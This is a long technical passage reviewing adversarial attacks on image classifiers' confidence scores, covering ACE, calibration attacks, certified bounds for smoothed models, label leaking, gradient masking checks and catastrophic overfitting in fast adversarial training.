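The gap between the two curves also gives a minimum number of images on which the larger budget did worse. Changing one score swaps at most one prediction in or out of the top k, so each such image can remove at most one error. Suppose the gap were one percentage point at a coverage of 0.8. With 50,000 images, the user keeps 40,000, so the gap would be 400 errors and the larger budget would have done worse on at least 400 images.

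### Brier score, log-likelihood and calibration error

The same guarantee holds for the top-label Brier score, and the proof is simpler. A right prediction contributes (1 − κ)², which grows as κ falls towards 0, and a wrong one contributes κ², which grows as κ rises. As the budget grows, every term rises or stays the same, so the average does too.

Galil and El-Yaniv report the original Brier score, which sums the squared errors over all classes and has no such guarantee. Suppose a correct prediction has a confidence of 0.51 and a single rival class has the other 0.49. The score is 0.49² + 0.49², or about 0.48. If the attack lowers the confidence to 0.45, as intended, and spreads the rest evenly over 100 other classes, the score falls to about 0.31, which is an improvement because lower Brier scores are better.

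Negative log-likelihood (NLL) has a similar gap. For a right prediction, NLL is −ln κ, which rises as κ falls. For a wrong prediction, it depends on the probability of the true class, which may rise together with κ. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to its wrong answer, 0.4 to another wrong class and 0.1 to the true one, and the attack changes these to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The model is now more confident in its mistake, but the NLL of this image has fallen from 2.30 to 1.61. This can't happen with only two classes, because whatever the wrong class gains, the true class loses. ResNet50's NLL fell in the black-box test while its AURC rose, but that alone doesn't show that the attack did worse on any image.

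ECE fails more thoroughly, because changes to right and wrong predictions in the same bin can cancel out. For example, a bin covering scores from 0.8 to 1 might hold ten predictions, eight of them right. The attack lowers the scores of the right predictions from 0.96 to 0.85 and raises those of the wrong ones from 0.94 to 0.97.

| Measure | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.031 | 0.486 |
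| Top-label Brier score | 0.178 | 0.206 |
| ECE | 0.156 | 0.074 |

The attack reversed a perfect ranking but halved the calibration error. The model was overconfident before the attack and most of its predictions are correct, so lowering the scores of those correct predictions brought average confidence closer to accuracy.

### A 100-step attack with non-monotone calibration error

Emde and colleagues provide a real case. They generalise ACE to a family of four attacks, which they call (η, ω)-ACE. Each solves

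max η · CE(f(x + γ), ω), subject to ‖γ‖ ≤ ε and an unchanged predicted class

Here γ is the perturbation, f(x + γ) is the vector of class probabilities, and CE is the cross-entropy for the label ω, which is either the true or the predicted label. The attack lowers the probability of that label when η = 1 and raises it when η = −1. The table gives their results for ResNet50 on ImageNet as calibration error in per cent, using bins with equal numbers of predictions.

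| Training | Attack | No attack | ε = 2/255 | ε = 3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Raises the true label | 3.70 | 1.06 | 10.62 |
| Ordinary | Lowers the true label | 3.70 | 47.23 | 46.92 |
| Ordinary | Raises the predicted label | 3.70 | 23.72 | 23.73 |
| Ordinary | Lowers the predicted label | 3.70 | 25.17 | 27.84 |
| Adversarial | Raises the true label | 9.03 | 7.36 | 8.51 |
| Adversarial | Lowers the true label | 9.03 | 11.62 | 12.21 |
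| Adversarial | Raises the predicted label | 9.03 | 0.91 | 3.42 |
| Adversarial | Lowers the predicted label | 9.03 | 13.54 | 14.28 |

The first row looks like a striking failure of the cure, because the error drops from 3.70 to 1.06 and then jumps to 10.62. The appendix describes a multi-step attack, with up to 100 steps of PGD within an ℓ∞ cube and a learning rate of 10 that drops automatically when progress stalls. (The rate presumably multiplies the raw gradient, because if the attack used only the gradient's signs, a rate of 10 would send every pixel to the edge of the cube.) Before each update, the attack checks the label and stops if it has changed.

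None of the four attacks is designed to maximise calibration error. An attack is always allowed to leave the image unchanged, so one that did maximise calibration error could never produce a lower value than no attack. Five of the sixteen results under attack are lower than the no-attack value.

The adversarially trained network must have been underconfident at the start, with answers that were right more often than its scores implied, because lowering its confidence makes calibration worse. Raising the predicted label's probability first closes that gap, taking the error from 9.03 to 0.91. Raising it a little further probably makes the network overconfident, and the error climbs to 3.42. PGD may have fully achieved its objective at both budgets, since calibration error can fall and then rise while confidence rises steadily.

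The 1.06 is harder to explain. For right predictions, the true label is the predicted label, so the two raising attacks are identical on them. ResNet50 gets about 24% of ImageNet wrong, and a model with a confidence of 1 in everything has a calibration error equal to its error rate. Raising the predicted label gave 23.7 at both budgets, so practically every score must have been close to 1. The attack that raises the true label must then also have pushed the right predictions close to 1, where they add almost nothing to the error. What remains is the error rate multiplied by the average confidence of the wrong predictions, and dividing one result by the other gives that average:

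| Test, ordinary training | Raises the true label | Raises the predicted label | Implied confidence of wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 2.49 | 5.19 | 0.48 |
| ImageNet, ε = 3/255 | 10.62 | 23.73 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet, ε = 2/255 | 1.06 | 23.72 | 0.04 |

Values a little under 0.5 make sense because, on a wrong prediction, the attack raises the true class until it almost ties with the predicted one, and each then has nearly half the probability. A value of 0.04 doesn't make sense, because the true class can't be more probable than the predicted class, so an attack meant to raise it would have left it at 4% or less. Either many images changed label in that run, or the 1.06 is a misprint for 10.6. A misprint would fit the other results for the ordinary network, three of which change at most modestly between the two budgets. The dip in the ordinary network is therefore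 poor evidence, but the one in the adversarially trained network is probably real.

If the implied confidences are accurate, this attack also *helps* anyone who uses the scores for ranking. Correct predictions would score near 1 and wrong ones near 0.45, so ranking by score would separate them almost perfectly, as it does for the badly calibrated stock-market model.

The attack that lowers the true label's probability is the closest to ACE, and it did by far the most damage. Its calibration error still fell slightly at the larger budget, from 47.23 to 46.92. Emde and colleagues regard ACE as essentially a special case of their attacks, but when the prediction is wrong, ACE raises the confidence of the wrong class, whereas this attack lowers the probability of the true one. Suppose the probabilities are 0.50 for the predicted class, 0.30 for another wrong class and 0.20 for the true class.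 A change to 0.48, 0.47 and 0.05 counts as progress for this attack, although κ has fallen. Even a perfect search would therefore guarantee only that NLL never falls as the budget grows. The small drop in calibration error could come from this mismatch, from ECE itself or from a search that did worse at the larger budget, and calibration error alone isn't enough to determine which.

### Bounds that hold against every attack

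A low score under attack may only mean that the attack was weak. The main proposal of Emde and colleagues avoids this problem by bounding the damage that any perturbation of a given size could do, found or not. It works for smoothed classifiers. These add random Gaussian noise to many copies of the input (100,000 in the main experiments), and return the most common class and the average probabilities. Averaging over noise limits how fast the output can change, and so gives two certificates for each image, which hold with high probability. One is a radius within which the predicted class can't change. The other is a range for the confidence:

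Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) − R/σ) ≤ κ after attack ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + R/σ)

Here R is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For κ = 0.80 and σ = 0.25, ignoring sampling error, the range is 0.74 to 0.85 at a radius of 0.05 and 0.52 to 0.95 at 0.20. Ranges for larger radii contain those for smaller ones, just as the sets of allowed perturbations do.

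The top-label Brier score is worst when every correct prediction has the lowest confidence in its range and every wrong prediction has the highest. On ImageNet, this certified worst-case score roughly doubles by a radius of 0.25 for models with little noise, and grows by less than half for models with more noise. By the ranking proof above, substituting the same confidences would also give a certified upper bound on AURC, though Emde and colleagues don't compute one.

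The worst case for calibration error is harder to find, because the errors of the scores that are worst for Brier may cancel within a bin. The certified calibration error is the highest ECE that any choice of perturbations up to R could produce. To estimate it, Emde and colleagues use a solver to assign each prediction to a bin and choose its confidence from the part of its range that falls in that bin, maximizing the sum of the bins' gaps between confidence and accuracy. The solver takes less than two minutes for 7,000 predictions and 15 bins.

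This calculation doesn't use an attack, but its result is still approximate. The estimate can be too low if the solver misses the maximum, or too high if the ranges include scores that no real perturbation can produce. *Calibration Attacks* tried certified confidence bounds on its own attacks and found error margins so wide that the attacks hardly differed.

For one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model with σ = 0.5, the certified values, in per cent, are:

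| Radius | Certified accuracy | Certified Brier score | Certified calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 63.5 | 19.0 | 16.3 |
| 0.20 | 58.9 | 20.6 | 29.6 |
| 0.50 | 49.5 | 23.5 | 37.7 |
| 1.00 | 34.3 | 32.9 | 52.8 |

Both bounds grow with the radius, as the exact ones must for a fixed set of predictions. In this table, however, Emde and colleagues count only the predictions whose class they can certify at each radius, and these become fewer as the radius grows, so even a worst case can appear to shrink. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the best certified Brier score among models with standard adversarial training falls from 6.79 at a radius of 0.05 to 6.53 at 0.10. The two figures may come from different models as well as different images.

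We can infer little from the certificates about the budgets at which ACE lost strength. Moving all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture by ε gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 388ε. That is 1.9 for a budget of 0.005 and 19 for 0.05, while the largest radius that Emde and colleagues certified on ImageNet is 3. Their bounds also apply only to smoothed models, whereas Galil and El-Yaniv attacked ordinary ones.

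## The same effect in attacks that change the label

Researchers have tested one-step and multi-step label attacks at different budgets since 2016, five years before the first results on ACE. In several of these tests, a larger budget did less damage. Most of those also included a multi-step attack, so they offer some evidence on whether more steps remove the effect.

### Budget sweeps on ImageNet

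In the sweep of Inception v3 described earlier, Kurakin and colleagues found that FGSM did little extra damage between 2 and 32 levels, while BIM stopped improving at about 48 levels and then fell behind FGSM. BIM's budget allowed a perturbation as damaging as FGSM's, which lies inside the same cube, but BIM didn't find one, even though it took enough steps to reach the cube's edge (roughly 1.25ε at small budgets and ε + 4 at large ones).

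A follow-up by the same team, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, gives exact figures for budgets up to 16 levels. It also tests attacks that raise the probability of the class the network considers least likely, in one step or in many. The table shows accuracy on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images for networks with ordinary training. (The FGSM row comes from a network at an earlier stage of training.)

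| Attack | No attack | 2 levels | 4 levels | 8 levels | 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.8% | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| The same, on a deeper network | 78.7% | 33.5% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 31.6% |
| BIM | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Many steps towards the least likely class | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

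Accuracy under FGSM never recovers in this range, but an eightfold larger budget lowers it by only four more points. The one-step attack that targets the least likely class does weaken, as accuracy is lowest at 4 and 8 levels and rises by 2.3 points at 16. With 50,000 images, chance would rarely move these figures by more than half a point, and the deeper network shows the same rise.

The multi-step version has the same goal and budgets, but accuracy falls with every increase in budget, down to 0.7%. In research on label attacks, this comparison comes closest to directly testing Galil and El-Yaniv's suggestion, and here taking many steps did remove the effect.

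The attack's goal also made a large difference. At 16 levels, both multi-step attacks took 20 steps, but BIM left about a quarter of the images correctly classified, while the other attack left almost none.

On the full validation set, accuracy under BIM does not rise when the budget grows from 4 levels to 16. A table in the first paper makes BIM look weaker at the larger budget, with accuracy rising from 12.7% to 28.4%, but each figure comes from a different random sample of 102 images.

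### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues also trained Inception v3 on a mix of ordinary and attacked images. After training with FGSM images, the network classified FGSM images better than ordinary ones. The next table compares this network with one trained on images from the one-step attack towards the least likely class, an attack that doesn't use the true label.

| Attack used in training | Attack used in the test | No attack | 2 levels | 4 levels | 8 levels | 16 levels |
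|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step, least likely class | The same | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |
| One step, least likely class | Many steps, least likely class | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| One step, least likely class | BIM | 77.4% | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

They call the effect in the first row label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute a simple, predictable perturbation, so the network can learn to recognise the pattern and infer the label from it. A label has leaked if the network classifies an image correctly when the attack used the true label but incorrectly when it did not. The MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM images in 2014 also leaked labels, though only 79 out of 10,000 at a budget of 0.3.

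Kurakin and colleagues report that the effect disappears under multi-step attacks, presumably because these attacks produce more varied perturbations. It also disappears when the attack doesn't use the true label, so they recommend using the predicted label instead.

This explanation may be incomplete. In the second row, accuracy still rises slightly between 2 and 8 levels, although the attack doesn't use the true label. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) also found label leaking without true labels and suggests a geometric cause. After a model was trained on one-step examples, its gradients at the original and perturbed images became slightly negatively correlated over a range of budgets. A step along the original gradient would then lower the loss instead of raising it, which is again overshoot, but here caused by training on the attack.

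*Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) uses the term "label leaking" more loosely, for any adversarially trained network that is more accurate under larger perturbations than under smaller ones. By that definition, the second row also shows label leaking.

ACE also uses the true label, to decide whether to raise or lower the confidence. But the networks in the dropout tests had not trained on ACE images, so they could not have learned its pattern. Label leaking therefore can't explain why ACE did less damage at the largest budget.

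### Turning odd results into checks

A network masks its gradients if they don't help an attacker find damaging perturbations that exist nearby. Gradient attacks then fail, and the network looks more robust than it is. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients. Some used operations with no useful gradient, some added randomness, and some chained so many computations together that the gradient vanished or exploded. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

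They list five signs of masked gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than multi-step attacks.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
- An attack with no limit on its budget fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* turned such signs into a checklist for anyone who tests a defence. It says that if success falls as the budget grows, "the attack is likely flawed". It also recommends doubling the number of steps to see whether success still rises, and plotting accuracy against budget until accuracy reaches zero. At a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

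Two of the signs appear in the results for Inception v3. The one-step attack on the least likely class became weaker at 16 levels, and FGSM beat BIM at the largest budgets. But that network was trained normally and had no defence, so the attacks were probably at fault.

ACE's results with dropout variance would also fail the budget check. Dropout is random, and random gradients are one of the problems Athalye and colleagues describe. But the damage fell most when ACE followed the gradient of softmax with dropout switched off, so randomness in the gradient can't be the main cause.

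The checklist asks for success to rise *strictly* with the budget, which is more than the nested-set argument guarantees. A flat curve is harmless if the attack already succeeds on every image. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) contains examples of both harmless and suspicious plateaus, in tests on medical images with budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. White-box success against vision transformers stayed between 99.5% and 100%, which left almost no room for improvement. Against convolutional networks it stayed between 93.1% and 94.1%, so the attack still failed on about 6% of images with a budget 16 times as large. The paper concludes that budget and success measure different things. An experimenter following the checklist would first look for a fault in the attack, such as steps too short to use the larger budgets.

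Passing the checks doesn't prove that an attack is strong. BIM passes the budget check on Inception v3, since accuracy falls from 31.4% to 25.9% without ever rising. But it still fails on about 25% of the images, and another attack could break nearly all of those within the same budget.

*DRIFT* (2025) reports a similarly regular curve for a defended vision transformer, whose accuracy under PGD fell from 76.1% to 58.6% as the perturbation budget rose from 2/255 to 20/255. But this PGD did not account for the defence, so the paper treats the figures only as an upper bound on robustness. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns that its own checks are neither necessary nor sufficient for a sound test.

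### Catastrophic overfitting

When Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on attacks with one fixed budget, it became robust only at that budget, so they drew a new budget at random for each training image. Later researchers found a more extreme version of this problem, which Wong, Rice and Kolter named catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free* (2020). A network being trained on one-step examples suddenly loses its resistance to PGD partway through training, while its resistance to FGSM improves.

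Wong and colleagues trained networks for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, then attacked them with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts.

| Attack used in training | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
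| PGD, 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% |

A random start made FGSM training almost as good as PGD training, but only with a moderate step. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* found that the random start only raises the budget at which training collapses. Training worked up to 6/255 without a random start and up to 9/255 with one, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was again zero. Training on two-step PGD also collapsed, at still larger budgets.

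The same paper followed one network through the collapse. Within an epoch (one pass through the training data), accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget fell from 0.95 to 0.05, so the gradient at the original image gave almost no information about the rest of the cube. Penalizing this disagreement between gradients during training prevented the collapse, which is good evidence that the disagreement is part of the cause.

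The problem occurred even in a network with a single layer of four filters, one of which had become an edge detector that amplified noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71.

*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2021) attributes catastrophic overfitting to training only on perturbations of the maximum size. The network learns to classify images correctly at the end of the step, but training doesn't correct its errors at points along the way. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) measured the result by shortening the FGSM step. Longer steps did more damage before catastrophic overfitting, but afterwards accuracy was lowest at about 20% of the full step, or 1.6 levels, and rose as the step grew longer.

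Such a network misclassifies some images on the line between the original image and the end of the FGSM step. ACE would miss these images because the full step leaves the label unchanged. Kim and colleagues' remedy is to search the same line for the shortest step that changes the label, and to train on the image at that step instead.

The pocket is a consequence of the collapse. When Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli examined the network batch by batch, accuracy under PGD fell first, and FGSM steps of every length became ineffective. Short steps became effective again only after accuracy under PGD had reached zero. They also trained a network on a one-step attack that adapts its length to each image. That network collapsed too, but without a pocket, and longer steps along the attack's direction still did more damage than shorter ones.

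*Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization* reports that a one-step attack meant to raise the loss on each training image lowered it on some of them. This is direct evidence that one gradient step can lower the loss it is meant to raise, at least in networks trained on such steps.

### Recent work on the collapse

*FastAT Benchmark* (2026) still describes catastrophic overfitting as a central obstacle to fast adversarial training. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a particular answer. On this view, the network has learned to treat the one-step perturbation as a trigger, which is close to the original explanation of label leaking.

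Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, looks for the cause of the collapse in the network's weights. The collapse took about 75 batches, judging by checkpoints saved every 25 batches. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on ordinary images rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout, at 44% to 46%. Moving from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness, so lowering the loss would do little to reverse the drift.

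Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their average whenever robustness on a validation set drops. This works only if the average is still robust, so Pan combines the reset with a training method designed to keep the average robust. On CIFAR-10, half of the runs with this training method collapsed without the reset, and none collapsed with it.

Multi-step attacks can also mislead if they take too few steps. After the collapse, the network had 86% accuracy against PGD with three steps of 2/255, but ten-step PGD broke it, so the three-step result was as misleading as FGSM's. Pan attributes this to flat regions in the loss, where short attacks stall and longer ones get through.

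### From labels to confidence scores

In these experiments, long enough multi-step attacks overcame the failures of one-step attacks. But accuracy measures only whether each image gets the right label, so it can miss a large amount of overshoot. Suppose a medium step lowers the confidence of a right prediction from 0.80 to 0.45, and a long step brings it back to 0.65, without changing the label. A label attack fails at both step sizes, so its curve is flat, while a confidence attack loses more than half its damage because the drop in confidence shrinks from 0.35 to 0.15.

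This may be why the effect looks much smaller for labels. On Inception v3, doubling the budget from 8 to 16 levels undid about 4% of the accuracy loss from the one-step attack on the least likely class. In the dropout test on MobileNetV2, raising ACE's budget from 0.005 to 0.05 undid 36% of the increase in AURC under the softmax-targeted attack. The networks and budgets differ, so the comparison is rough. Kurakin and colleagues tried a one-step attack that makes predictions less certain by raising their entropy, but they reported only accuracy.

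The budget check applies to confidence scores with little change, because the worst-case damage to each score can't shrink as the budget grows. The test with an unlimited budget needs a different target, since a confidence attack doesn't change accuracy. In this test, an attacker could replace each image with any other image that gets the same predicted class. Correct predictions could then get very low scores and wrong ones very high scores, so AURC should reach the value for a completely reversed ranking. If AURC levels off well below this value at very large budgets, the attack has not found the worst case.

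Once a label attack crosses the decision boundary, the attacker can keep that perturbation and stop. A confidence attack on a correct prediction works best just before the boundary, and a step that crosses it is useless. PGD's projection doesn't prevent such crossings, so a confidence attack needs an extra rule to handle them.

Label attacks also provide almost no evidence about images that the network already misclassifies. These images count as errors before the attack begins, so a label attack doesn't need to raise the network's confidence in its wrong predictions. They matter most for ACE because they probably account for most of the lost damage. Only multi-step attacks on confidence itself can show whether more steps help with these images.

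## Multi-step attacks on confidence that keep the label

An attack that lowers the confidence of a correct prediction has to stop short of the decision boundary. With two classes, the boundary is the set of inputs where κ = 0.5, so the score falls fastest toward the boundary. Close to it, the steps that would lower the score most would also change the label.

With K classes, the score can fall as low as 1/K without a change of label, but only near a point where all the classes tie. To get there from a two-way tie, the attack has to move the image along the boundary, but the gradient of κ usually points across it.

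### Rejecting, shrinking or thinning a step

An iterative attack can deal with a step that would change the label in several ways. Suppose a model's confidence on an image is 0.90 and falls by 0.10 for every 0.001 the image moves in the attack's direction. The predicted class changes at a distance of 0.004. The attack tries ten steps, starting with a step length of 0.0015.

| Rule | Distance after ten tries | Confidence left |
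|---|---|---|
| Reject a step that changes the label | 0.00300 | 0.600 |
| Reject it and halve the step length | 0.00398 | 0.502 |
| Apply each step to a random 5% of the pixel values | Equivalent to 0.00075 | 0.825 |

Rejection alone leaves the attack stuck, because the image hasn't moved, so the gradient is the same and the attack proposes the same step again. (The attack by Emde and colleagues, which stops at the first change of label, would also end at 0.600 here.) A random search doesn't get stuck this way, because its next proposal is different.

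Shrinking the step lets an attack get close to the boundary in a few tries. ACE also shrinks its step, but it always starts again from the original image.

Thinning a step means applying it to only some of the pixel values. In the straight-line approximation, each pixel value contributes separately to the change in confidence, so a random 5% of them produce about 5% of the change. Thinning prevents most boundary crossings, but it also slows the attack on images far from a boundary. Its advantage is that each proposal differs from the last, so one rejection doesn't block the attack permanently.

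### Four objectives

*Calibration Attacks*, by Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, contains the broadest set of tests of iterative attacks that keep the label. It defines four attacks, each of which minimises a quantity for the predicted class k:

- The underconfidence attack minimises pₖ − maxⱼ≠ₖ pⱼ, the gap between the predicted class and its strongest rival.
- The overconfidence attack minimises 1 − pₖ.
- The maximum miscalibration attack applies the underconfidence attack to right predictions and the overconfidence attack to wrong ones, as ACE does.
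- The random confidence attack draws a target score for each image, between 1/K and 1, and moves the confidence towards it.

The underconfidence objective differs slightly from κ. If the top two probabilities go from 0.55 and 0.20 to 0.58 and 0.40, κ rises, but the objective improves because the gap shrinks from 0.35 to 0.18. The objective is also at its minimum whenever the top two classes tie, whether they have 0.5 each or 0.1 each.

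Obadinma and colleagues prove that the combined attack can raise ECE to at most 1 − q/K, where q is the model's accuracy and K is the number of classes. Their ResNet-50 has an accuracy of 88.1% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, so the limit is 0.99. To reach it, every correct prediction would need a confidence of 0.01. If confidence fell only to 0.5, a two-way tie, on correct predictions and reached 1 on wrong ones, ECE would be about 0.56.

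### PGD with most of each step removed

The white-box version uses PGD with ten steps of 5/255 and a budget of 0.05. Obadinma and colleagues found that just stopping PGD from changing the label often worked badly, because it blocked so many updates. They therefore drop a random part of each update, using the shares that worked best in their experiments: 95% for the underconfidence attack and 20% for the overconfidence attack.

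The black-box version uses Square Attack, which needs no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes to the image and keeps only those that improve the objective and leave the label unchanged. Obadinma and colleagues gave it 1,000 iterations and the same budget. They ran both versions on 500 test images per dataset and averaged the results over three trained copies of each network. The table shows ECE under the combined attack. ViT is a vision transformer, GTSRB is a set of German traffic signs, and Caltech-101 contains photographs of objects in 101 classes.

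| Network | Dataset | No attack | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | Median queries for Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 0.052 | 0.187 | 0.606 | 42 |
| ResNet-50 | GTSRB | 0.019 | 0.226 | 0.419 | 102 |
| ResNet-50 | Caltech-101 | 0.035 | 0.375 | 0.397 | 287 |
| ViT | CIFAR-100 | 0.064 | 0.260 | 0.616 | 63 |
| ViT | GTSRB | 0.040 | 0.302 | 0.519 | 88 |
| ViT | Caltech-101 | 0.137 | 0.488 | 0.415 | 270 |

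On CIFAR-100, Square Attack, which uses random search, did far more damage than PGD, which uses exact gradients. Square Attack passed 0.56, so it must have pushed confidence in many correct predictions below 0.5, which requires ties among more than two classes. PGD's combined attack left ResNet-50 with an average confidence of 0.746. Even if confidence in every wrong prediction had reached 1, confidence in the correct ones would still have averaged 0.71.

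*Calibration Attacks* attributes this to the requirement that the label stay the same. The updates that would change the confidence most would also change the class, so PGD can't use them, and most of the perturbation comes from much weaker updates.

The differences between datasets fit this explanation. PGD did best on Caltech-101, where Square Attack needed the most queries and confidence was apparently hardest to move. When confidence is harder to move, an update of a given size is less likely to cross a decision boundary.

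But the settings probably matter as much as the rule. A full step of 5/255 is about 0.02, nearly nine times the average step that ACE accepted on ImageNet with a budget of 0.005. Steps that long would cross the boundary on most images, so the attack had to weaken them. Dropping 95% of each update has roughly the same predicted effect as shortening the step to 0.001, but a shorter step could have adapted to each image.

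Dropping updates also leaves most of the budget unused. If each step draws a new random 5% of the pixel values and moves them by the full 5/255, about 60% of the values never change in ten steps. Only about 1% move the three times needed to reach the edge of the budget. The average change is at most 0.01, a fifth of the budget. Raising ε above 0.05 would therefore make almost no difference to this attack, and a flat curve in a sweep over larger ε would only reflect the attack's settings.

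### The overconfidence attack also fell short

The label rule can't easily explain why PGD was also weaker than Square Attack at raising confidence. On CIFAR-100, the overconfidence attack raised ResNet-50's average confidence from 0.916 to 0.951 with PGD and to 0.996 with Square Attack. PGD reached a lower average confidence in all six combinations of network and dataset, although by only 0.002 in one.

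The length of the step is a more likely cause, since this attack moves images away from the boundary and keeps 80% of each update. Input gradients on ImageNet lose much of their accuracy within one pixel level, and each step here moves a pixel by five levels. Overshoot would be consistent with the result, but Obadinma and colleagues don't report how confidence changed from step to step. They also average over right and wrong predictions together, whereas ACE probably became less damaging mainly on the wrong ones.

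Raising confidence is also harder than lowering it for Square Attack. For CIFAR-100 images with a confidence near 0.90 on ResNet-50, it needed 8.5 queries on average to lower the score by ten percentage points and 36.5 to raise it as far as it could, to 0.99. Softmax accounts for part of the difference. In log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), going from 0.90 to 0.99 is three times as far as going from 0.90 to 0.80. Starting from 0.80, the upward move is only 1.5 times as far as the downward one, and it took 1.5 times as many queries (9.8 against 6.5). On ViT, however, it took six times as many, so the scale of the scores doesn't fully explain the difference.

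The PGD results suggest that ECE can understate an attack's harm. The combined attack should do more harm than the underconfidence attack alone, but with PGD it gave a lower ECE in all six combinations (0.187 against 0.213 for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100). A weak attack leaves right and wrong predictions in the same confidence bins, where their errors can cancel. With Square Attack, which separates right and wrong predictions better, the combined attack gave the higher ECE in five of the six combinations.

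### A sweep that rises and then levels off

Obadinma and colleagues also varied the budget, testing 0.005, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. They ran all four attacks on ResNet-50 with CIFAR-100, and the combined attack on ViT and on ResNet-50 with the other two datasets. As the budget grew, ECE rose sharply and then levelled off. The combined attack did the most damage throughout.

The sweep covers perturbation budgets from 0.005 to 0.05, the range in which ACE's damage to dropout variance fell as the budget grew. It shows that an iterative attack on confidence can avoid this drop. But every point comes from Square Attack, so the sweep is evidence about iterative search, not PGD.

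Square Attack never accepts a change that makes its objective worse, which protects each run from overshoot. But each budget has its own run, so the curve could still fall as ε grows. Square Attack also proposes changes close to the edge of the budget, so a larger ε means larger jumps in the pixels it changes. The absence of a visible fall is therefore informative, although a small fall might not show up in ECE.

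In a test of up to 5,000 iterations on CIFAR-100, ECE was already high after 100 iterations and nearly stopped rising after about 500.

### Detection and defence

Attacks that keep the label are often harder to detect. Obadinma and colleagues tested three detectors on ResNet-50, including SpectralDefense, which checks an image's frequencies for traces of an attack. They measured each detector by AUC, the chance that it ranks an attacked image above a clean one, where guessing gives 50%. On CIFAR-100, SpectralDefense scored 100% against ordinary PGD but 64.8% against the combined confidence attack with PGD. On GTSRB, it detected both attacks almost equally well (99.4% and 99.0%).

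They also compared ways of protecting a model against the combined attack with Square Attack. The table gives ECE for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100.

| Defence | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Adversarial training on confidence attacks | 0.048 | 0.504 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| AAA | 0.038 | 0.225 |
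| Compression scaling | 0.051 | 0.218 |

Temperature scaling divides all logits by a constant chosen on clean data, which improves calibration only when there is no attack. With ResNet-50, training on confidence attacks helped less than ordinary adversarial training on all three datasets, possibly because the training images came from the weak PGD version of the attack.

AAA changes the logits slightly to mislead attacks that search by querying the model, so its good result against Square Attack may not carry over to gradient attacks. *Calibration Attacks* introduces compression scaling, which moves low scores into a narrow band of high ones. This suits an accurate model, whose scores ought to be high. But compression scaling largely keeps the order of the scores, so it can't repair a ranking, and a lender who funds the top of the list would gain almost nothing from it.

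### PGD that checks each step

A more ambitious defence, *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019), trains a network to spread its probability more evenly across classes as a perturbation grows. At half the training budget, the target distribution is already almost uniform. The user then rejects predictions whose confidence is below a threshold, set to reject at most 1% of correctly classified clean images.

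To beat this defence, an attacker needs a wrong answer with a high score, so the attack maximises the probability of the strongest wrong class. It has to change the label of any image the network classifies correctly. For images the network already misclassifies, the goal is almost the same as ACE's, except that one wrong class may replace another.

Stutz and colleagues add momentum and backtracking to PGD:

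1. Take the signs of the gradient and blend them with the previous direction, with weights of 0.1 and 0.9.
2. Try a step in the blended direction, clip it to the budget and run the network on the result.
3. If the objective has risen, accept the step. Otherwise stay put and divide the step length by 1.1.
4. After a fixed number of steps, usually 1,000, return the point with the highest score.

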